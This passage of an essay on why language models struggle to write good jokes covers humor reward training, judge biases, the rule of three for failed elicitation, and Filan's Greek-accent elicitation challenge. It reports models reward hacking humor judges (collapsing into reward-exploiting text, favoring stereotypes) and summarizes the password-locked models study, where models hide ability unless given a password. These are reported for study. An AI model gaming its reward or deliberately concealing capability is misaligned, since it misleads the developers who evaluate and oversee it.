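Llama's preferences also look rather like GPT-4.1's. For a headline reporting that Denzel Washington no longer watches movies, Llama's top-ranked joke had him whispering spoilers to his Oscar until the statue begged for a projector, after which his television got a nomination for "Best Supporting Flatscreen". Llama ranked a line saying that "even he's tired of seeing Denzel Washington on a screen" 23rd out of 24. The second joke is shorter, and its ending makes sense of the headline. Across all the prompts, the neurotic's jokes won 63% of their comparisons and the wordsmith's only 35%, so the training examples contained few puns.

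The three people who judged 60 pairs of jokes all agreed on 31.7% of the pairs. Three people choosing at random would all agree on about 25%, and with 60 pairs the difference could easily be due to chance. These votes therefore can't confirm the ranking.

### Why preference training added nothing

DPO made no measurable difference, and the GRPO variant did worse than imitation alone. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that the imitation examples were already so good that the preferences added little. That is plausible, especially since the same judge supplied both the examples and the preferences.

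HumorGen's losses suggest another possibility, which is that the model memorized its training pairs without learning a preference that applied to new jokes. DPO minimizes a loss that equals ln 2, or about 0.69, for a model that has learned nothing about which joke in a pair is better. HumorGen's loss fell to 0.51 on the training pairs but never went below 0.74 on pairs held back for testing. More varied pairs might have worked better.

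Ajayi and Mitra also trained the model on 998 jokes by the comedian Shaun Eli, and its rating fell from 1084 to 653. They attribute the drop to stand-up's dependence on live delivery. But only language models judged the results, and such judges have often scored machine-written jokes as highly as the best human ones, so people might not have found the same drop.

### A judge trained on people's votes

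An obvious improvement is to train the judge on people's preferences. Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, did this for New Yorker captions and for Hossain's one-word headline edits. A Qwen3 model first imitated good human examples, then trained with GRPO on the reward

r = α × (humor judge's score) + β × (surprise and relevance).

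Here α and β are weights. The last term uses a fixed copy of the model to measure how improbable a caption is and how closely it relates to the cartoon. Relevance is included so that random words don't score well.

Training with GRPO did not make the model funnier than training it only to imitate people. Some GRPO versions were statistically indistinguishable from the imitation-only model, and others collapsed into text that exploited the reward. Two other training methods, including DPO, made no difference either. In 920 rankings of captions, people strongly preferred the human ones and did not rate the GRPO captions above those from the imitation-only model.

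Lange traces the failure to the rewards, which measured incongruity but not whether anything resolved it. In the cartoon with the giant coffee mugs, for example, "Can you please pass the stapler?" would be relevant to the office meeting and fairly unexpected over a mug that size. But unlike the cow, it wouldn't explain why the mugs are so big.

The humor judge had learned surface features such as tone. For one cartoon, people preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists", which works only if the reader sees the hunters in the drawing as parasites on an elephant's skin. The judge scored it far below "I prefer it to the spray", a line that would suit almost any cartoon about skin. Removing the @ sign from a caption also raised its score about 70% of the time, although the sign has nothing to do with humor.

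Training on the headlines narrowed the vocabulary as well. The GRPO models mostly used the same replacement words as before training, but repeated the most common ones more often. So reinforcement learning can make mode collapse worse even when the reward comes from people's votes.

### When the right answer is already known

Vural and colleagues, a team at Koç University in Istanbul that includes Bob Mankoff, had more success with reinforcement learning, but they trained models to choose captions, not to write them. Their model first read discussions and guides by caption writers, then imitated worked examples that DeepSeek-R1 had written to an expert template. In the final stage it picked captions and earned the reward

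R = λ₁ × correct + λ₂ × format + [if correct] × (λ₃ × perception + λ₄ × style).

The λs are weights. For ranking, "correct" means that the model picked the caption the crowd preferred. Another model judges whether the reasoning is well written and mentions what matters in the drawing, but those points count only when the choice is correct. This prevents one form of reward hacking, in which the model earns points for explaining the wrong caption fluently.

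In December 2026, The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* reported that non-experts averaged 65.6% on ranking, compared with 76.1% for the best model. It also asked whether a model that understands humor will be able to write it.

The training doesn't carry over directly from choosing captions to writing them. A program can check a model's choice among old captions against the votes people have already cast, but a newly written caption has no votes, so a judge has to predict them. Lange's models exploited that kind of prediction. The Koç model could serve as the judge, but it would have to score many captions unlike any it had seen, including the strange ones that training tends to produce.

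### Jokes that score well because they offend

Rewards for humor may also favor offensive jokes. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had six open models complete 10,000 jokes from Reddit. The set-ups were harmless, but each had originally led to a punchline based on a stereotype. A judge trained on Reddit votes scored the new jokes, and a language model labeled them "not funny", "amusing" or "hilarious".

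Both judges rated jokes with stereotypes higher. The language model labeled 81% of strongly stereotypical jokes hilarious, compared with 69% of those without stereotypes. Because it gave most jokes this label, it didn't distinguish well between them, and the correlation between its humor and stereotype labels was only about 0.10. Even so, GRPO responds to small differences within a group, so a weak bias could grow over many rounds. Dogra and colleagues didn't test this because they did not train any models.

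It is less clear that people share the bias. Dogra and colleagues studied the machine-written satirical headlines from Horvitz's study and found stereotypes more often in those that people considered funny. Pooled across the three models that wrote the headlines, the rates were about 21% for the funny ones and 13% for the others. With fewer than 300 headlines, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The toxicity results are harder to trust, because the language model that measured toxicity in this part of the study also labeled over 80% of the original, serious headlines toxic. In HaHackathon, people found offensive jokes slightly less funny.

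A model that learns to use stereotypes is hacking the reward if the judges prefer them but the audience doesn't. If the audience also prefers them, the judges are right about what gets laughs, but the reward leaves out something else that developers care about. A better humor judge would solve only the first problem. Asking for inoffensive jokes reduced the share with stereotypes from 61% to 44% for one Mistral model and from 61% to 52% for OLMo-2 13B.

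### Karpathy's explanation for stale jokes

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, attributes models' stale jokes to which skills developers train with reinforcement learning. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, he described training on "automatically verifiable rewards" as the year's major new stage of training. A program can check the answer to a math problem or run a piece of code, but it can't check whether a joke is funny.

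Karpathy observed in a March 2026 interview that the best models still tell the same joke they told four years earlier, that atoms make up everything, according to the interview notes *No Priors*. He compared using one to talking to "an extremely brilliant PhD student" and a 10-year-old at the same time. *AI insights* paraphrases his explanation, which was that humor is outside the reinforcement learning loop.

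In a post from April 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), he gave two reasons for the uneven progress. He wrote that coding has rewards a program can verify, while writing is "much harder to explicitly judge", and that coding is worth more to business customers, so more people work on improving it. In another post, quoted by The Decoder, he asked how anyone could give "an objective reward" for telling a joke.

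The atoms joke is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is the response to a plain request, and models have told quite different jokes when users asked for five at once. Reinforcement learning also already shapes jokes to some extent, since it is used in post-training on human preferences, which may itself have made the familiar jokes more common. Training on verifiable problems has benefits beyond code and mathematics too. Narad and colleagues found that models trained to reason on such problems also got better at explaining cartoons.

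His point about rewards is better supported. The Qwen experiment and Lange's thesis both included joke writing in the training loop, and the jokes did not get funnier. Training on humor will therefore not be enough without a judge that stays reliable as the model trains against it. But both projects were small, so they can't show what a large company could achieve if it thought jokes were worth the money.

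People could also score the new jokes directly during training. Two hundred rounds of 64 jokes, with ten ratings per joke, would take 128,000 ratings, fewer than HaHackathon collected. Human raters would probably soon stop rewarding bonus endings and laughing emojis, but a model could still learn to get high ratings with stereotypes or familiar jokes.

Some developers already train models on creative writing. Moonshot AI, for example, trained Kimi K2 using rubrics for qualities such as clarity and tone, and the model ranked second to GPT-5 in *HumorGen*. The rubrics may have made Kimi K2 funnier, but the rankings came from model judges, so the training may instead have taught it to write what such judges score highly.

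## What can be inferred when no attempt succeeds

A tester may try several prompts, many drafts and some extra training and still not get a joke that makes anyone laugh. These failures are stronger evidence that the model can't write one if the tester made many varied attempts and would have noticed a success.

People can get good jokes out of language models, since Toplyn and Amir's program drew as much laughter from live audiences as a professional writer did. But a single tester often fails to get any from a particular model, as in *LaughBench*.

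### What a run of failures rules out

As with a batch of drafts, if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability

(1 − p)^n.

A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore fails 100 times running in 37% of cases.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate still plausible after n failures is the p that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so p is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. Ten failures are consistent with any rate up to 26%, a hundred with rates up to 3%, and a thousand with rates up to 0.3%. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

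Success rates of a few percent matter in comedy. *The Onion*'s staff printed 16 of about 600 headlines. A random sample of 100 of those headlines would include none of the 16 about one time in 20.

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a certain side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, and also how thoroughly they looked for the side effect. With jokes, the looking is usually the weaker part. If raters recognize only a share s of good jokes, the limit rises from 3/n to

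3 / (ns).

With s at one half, a hundred failures leave open any rate up to 6%.

The limit also applies only to the method that produced the failures. For example, Jentzsch and Kersting's thousand plain requests to ChatGPT provide little evidence of how it would have responded to other requests.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

A run of failures has at least four possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or post-training may have hidden it. Selection may be poor, so that the model writes good jokes but a judge picks worse ones. Or measurement may be poor, so that the jokes are good but the raters or the test fail to detect it. The table shows what each explanation predicts when a tester changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed.

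| | New prompt | More drafts | Better judge | More training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Little effect | Still no good jokes | Nothing to find | A few examples don't help, though extensive teaching might |
| Hidden by post-training | Large effect, mainly with prompts unlike an ordinary request | Little effect while the drafts stay alike | Little effect | A few good examples bring the ability back |
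| Poor selection | Little effect on the final picks | More good jokes in the pile, but the judge still misses them | Much better picks from the same drafts | Little effect if the same judge supplies the reward |
| Poor measurement | Little effect on scores | Little effect on scores | Jokes that had failed now succeed | Real gains don't appear in the scores |

Someone has to read a program's drafts to tell whether it can't write good jokes or writes them but fails to select them. Generating more drafts isn't enough, because the program keeps submitting bad jokes in both cases. The post *I have no sense of humor and I must laugh* describes an early test of this kind, in which a user found about 10% of GPT-4's jokes decent and original but found GPT-4 much worse at judging whether a joke was funny. The result reflects one person's taste, but it fits the pattern that poor selection would produce.

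The explanations can also combine, so that every attempt fails even though no single fault is extreme. Suppose a model would write a good joke once in 20 attempts with an ideal prompt, but post-training and a plain request reduce this to once in 100. If the rater recognizes half of the good jokes, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.005, and 100 attempts all fail 61% of the time.

In a 2024 discussion under the LessWrong post *The Last Laugh*, one participant predicted that a model of GPT-4's level would match the top 1% of professional comedians if developers trained it for humor. The participant began to doubt this after spending several hours trying to get original jokes from Gemini, GPT-4 and Claude 3. They wrote that post-training could still be the cause, but that the problem did "seem like an intelligence issue".

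A commenter later reported in the same discussion that Claude 3.6 could reliably write jokes, even the kind that an alien in an alien environment might tell. The commenter's only standard was whether they would call the results jokes. The hours of failure were a poor guide to what newer models could do, but Claude 3.6's success doesn't prove that the older models had a hidden ability, because it may have been a better model.

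### Jokes as steps into a new dimension

*Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?*, a post on the blog Bentham's Newsletter, argues that language models really do lack the ability to write good jokes, or at least are weak at it. The blogger asked the leading models for ten original jokes and thought them very bad. In one, a chemistry student discovers an element that exists only on Mondays, which puts it on the "weakly table".

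The post explains the failure with an idea from Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). Suppose someone has measured the temperature at several places along a straight road. Estimating it between two of those places is interpolation, and estimating it further along the road, beyond them all, is extrapolation. Estimating it in a field beside the road is hyperpolation, because the field is off the line where all the measurements were taken.

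More exactly, let the known examples be points x₁, x₂ and so on, and try to write a new point as a weighted sum of them,

Σ αᵢxᵢ, with the weights αᵢ adding up to 1.

The task is interpolation if a weighted sum with all weights between 0 and 1 produces the point, extrapolation if producing it requires at least one weight outside that range, and hyperpolation if no weights produce it.

Hyperpolation can work when the larger pattern is simpler than the part already seen. In Ord's example, a lamp casts a curved patch of light on a wall, and the edge of the patch follows √(x² + 1). Replacing the 1 with y² gives √(x² + y²), which describes a cone. Someone who makes that step can predict where the light falls in the rest of the room.

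According to the post, models are superb at interpolation and extrapolation but poor at hyperpolation, which new jokes and new scientific ideas both require. Its main evidence is that the number of wholly AI-driven scientific discoveries was "precisely zero". Ord had also pointed to the lack of new results in mathematics and science, but warned that this sort of originality is hard to measure.

That evidence no longer exists. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, as saying that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" and calling the construction "alien". *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved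 the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

A defender of the argument can reply that mathematics is special because a program can check a proof. This is a good reply, but it changes the explanation of why models fail at jokes. Ord's account of how evolution finds new kinds of organism separates mutation, which proposes something new, from the environment, which tests whether it works. If models can propose strange and original constructions when a proof checker tests them, their trouble with jokes may lie in the testing. In that case the fault is poor selection, or training without a reliable reward, rather than an inability to leave familiar ground.

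It is also doubtful that most jokes need a new dimension. Ord cites the philosopher Margaret Boden, who distinguishes creativity that combines familiar ideas, explores an existing space of ideas, or transforms that space, and he connects hyperpolation with the third kind. The caption about passing the cow combines the familiar ideas of coffee, milk and cows, and its originality lies in choosing them for that drawing. Even according to the post, models already write superb parodies, including one of the theologian David Bentley Hart complaining about French fries. Parody is a kind of humor, so by that account models lack only part of the ability.

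### Jokes for insiders

The programmer Bram Cohen argues in *How Humor Works* that laughter is basically a signal that people belong to the same group. A joke identifies insiders, outsiders or both, and often the insiders are just the people who get it. He thinks small children love the joke about the chicken crossing the road because adults have warned them never to cross one alone. The chicken is even smaller and slower than they are, yet it planned its crossing and arrived safely. Adults miss the joke because they see nothing remarkable in crossing a road.

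Explaining a joke spoils it by letting everyone understand it, so people rarely explain jokes. Cohen believes that models' training data therefore contains many jokes but few explanations, and that models treat humor as mostly a matter of incongruity, as an outsider would.

This view has some merit, and Veale also observes that comedians can play one part of an audience against another and find humor in the gap between them. But models now explain most jokes well. OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of the required points on HumorBench, so a shortage of printed explanations can't have kept it from understanding cartoons. Cohen's account is also hard to test as it stands, because every joke separates the people who get it from those who don't.

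A language model's training data includes what nurses, lawyers and chess players write to each other. The model usually has no information about its audience, but a prompt can supply it. Kim and Chilton's caption system, which was aimed at one young audience, beat a plain prompt, though extra training and selection also helped.

A better test would ask a model to write jokes for night-shift nurses, then have nurses and other people rate them alongside jokes for a general audience. If the nurses didn't prefer the jokes written for them, the model would have missed what amuses them even when it knew who they were. If they did, Cohen would have identified a gap in how people prompt models rather than a missing ability.

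### Testing the search on abilities that are there

A failed search for an ability is better evidence if the same search works when the ability is known to exist. Let d be the probability that a search finds an ability that is there, and suppose the tester starts out 50% confident that the model has it. After a failed search, the tester's confidence should be

(1 − d) / (2 − d).

Someone who is 50% confident that a model can write good jokes should become less confident if every attempt to get one fails. If the attempts had a 90% chance of getting a good joke from a model that can write them, confidence should fall to 9%. If the chance was 20%, it should fall only to 44%. Most people who give up on a model's jokes don't know what that chance was for their own attempts.

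*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to measure how well a search works. The researchers trained models to perform well at tasks such as mathematics and programming only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

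Fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered most of a locked model's hidden ability, and for tasks with long answers a single example was often enough. One worked solution can't teach a model mathematics, so the skill must already have been there. Reinforcement learning was less reliable, because a locked model that was very weak at a task produced too few correct answers to reward.

In the study's terms, a model *exhibits* an ability if it performs well across typical versions of a task, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself, such as a translation request that includes a dictionary. Similarly, telling a model to combine a grudge with a bag of potato chips supplies half the joke. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this definition makes it hard to show that a model does *not* possess an ability,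 because someone may yet find a reasonable prompt that works.

The same method would suit humor. A researcher could lock a model's ability to write valid puns of the "dogma" type, whose form a program can largely check, and see how often other people uncover it with their own prompts and judges. The results would be only a rough guide to natural cases. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the hidden task well, and they warn that abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to reach.

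### Twenty failures with Greek accents

A more natural case is *My unsupervised elicitation challenge*, from April 2026, in which Filan described a fill-in-the-blank exercise from an early chapter of an Ancient Greek textbook. Claude Opus 4.6 got it wrong, and Filan could see the mistakes after only a week of study. The model corrected them when given somewhat specific hints. The challenge was for people who knew no Greek to get a perfect answer from Opus 4.6, and Filan later offered $100 and a textbook as a prize.

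The mistakes were in the accents, which change with the surrounding words. "Greek" on its own is Ἑλληνικός, but in "Greek word" the accent on its last vowel turns the other way, giving Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος. Opus 4.6 adjusted some accents and missed others.

Filan received a little over 20 submissions, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded, according to *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026). Participants typically told the model to check its work, or generated many answers and let the model pick the best. Filan had the impression that these methods did worse on average than just giving the model the exercise with extended thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, who had led the study of locked models, spent about $100 on a system of several cooperating agents and failed too.

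Yet the model apparently knew the rules. When Filan translated the passage into English and had Opus 4.6 translate it back, all the accents were right. One participant learned the answer after a failed attempt, and later got a correct result from Opus 4.6 by stressing how much room it had to think and how strict the grader would be. The participant did not reveal the answer to the model.

Under the table of four explanations, this would have looked like a missing ability, because new prompts, more drafts and a second look all failed. But none of these was the right change. Opus 4.6 never treated accents as something to check, and for some words it never produced the correct form, so a judge had no correct version to choose. Twenty attempts that miss the same thing are closer to one failure than to 20 independent ones, so the rule of three would have been badly misleading.

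Poor measurement may also explain the failures. One reader objected that the natural way to fill in a blank is to insert a word without changing its accent. Filan thinks the exercise was fair, but the model may have been answering a slightly different question.

Just over a week after the challenge began, Anthropic released Opus 4.7. It failed when Filan first tried it because its optional reasoning was off. With reasoning on, it solved the exercise in one attempt. Filan guessed that the new model was generally more capable and perhaps also divided Greek text into tokens more conveniently. A reader compared the two models' tokens and found that both models split the Greek in basically the same way, which makes the second guess less likely.

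Filan could tell whether an attempt was right because Filan knew the correct answer. Somebody who gets a bad joke from a model doesn't know whether a hint is missing, or which one. Other researchers have tried to elicit good answers on tasks that people can't check, either by training models on easier versions of the task or by using no human labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the datasets behind earlier successes may have made these methods look better than they are. On three sets of more realistic tests, they found no reliable technique.

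### Progress that a yes-or-no verdict hides

A series of failures can also hide improvement. In an informal experiment from 2026, a researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code to reproduce a 2018 study. In that study, two players argue about which digit an image shows and take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met.

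Attempts had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5, but almost all of them failed until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly when attempts were judged only as right or wrong. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that were nearly correct. Some had errors as small as a missing minus sign, which made the two opponents cooperate.

If a program must meet 14 requirements and meets each one independently with probability q, it is fully correct with probability q^14.

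| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |

Going from 50% to 80% is a large improvement, yet someone who saw only three attempts would probably see three failures both times.

Jokes may work the same way, because one weak word or a misplaced punchline can ruin a good idea. In one joke from *The Last Laugh*, a sloth wakes in a panic because it is late for its 9:02 nap, shuffles to its hammock, and arrives at 9:03. A commenter called it "almost good". A tester who records only whether a joke is funny would score it the same as another joke from that test, about a sloth that makes a poor secret agent because it is always hanging around. *LaughBench*'s tester noticed a similar difference when the newest models' jokes drew smiles but no laughs.

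Pairwise comparisons would measure such progress better than a yes-or-no verdict, because raters could compare each new model's jokes with its predecessor's even if they thought all of them poor. A checklist like the one for the code would be riskier. That checklist was written for a single task with a known solution, whereas a joke can meet every item on a list and still not be funny, as with o4-mini's joke about the sourdough starter.
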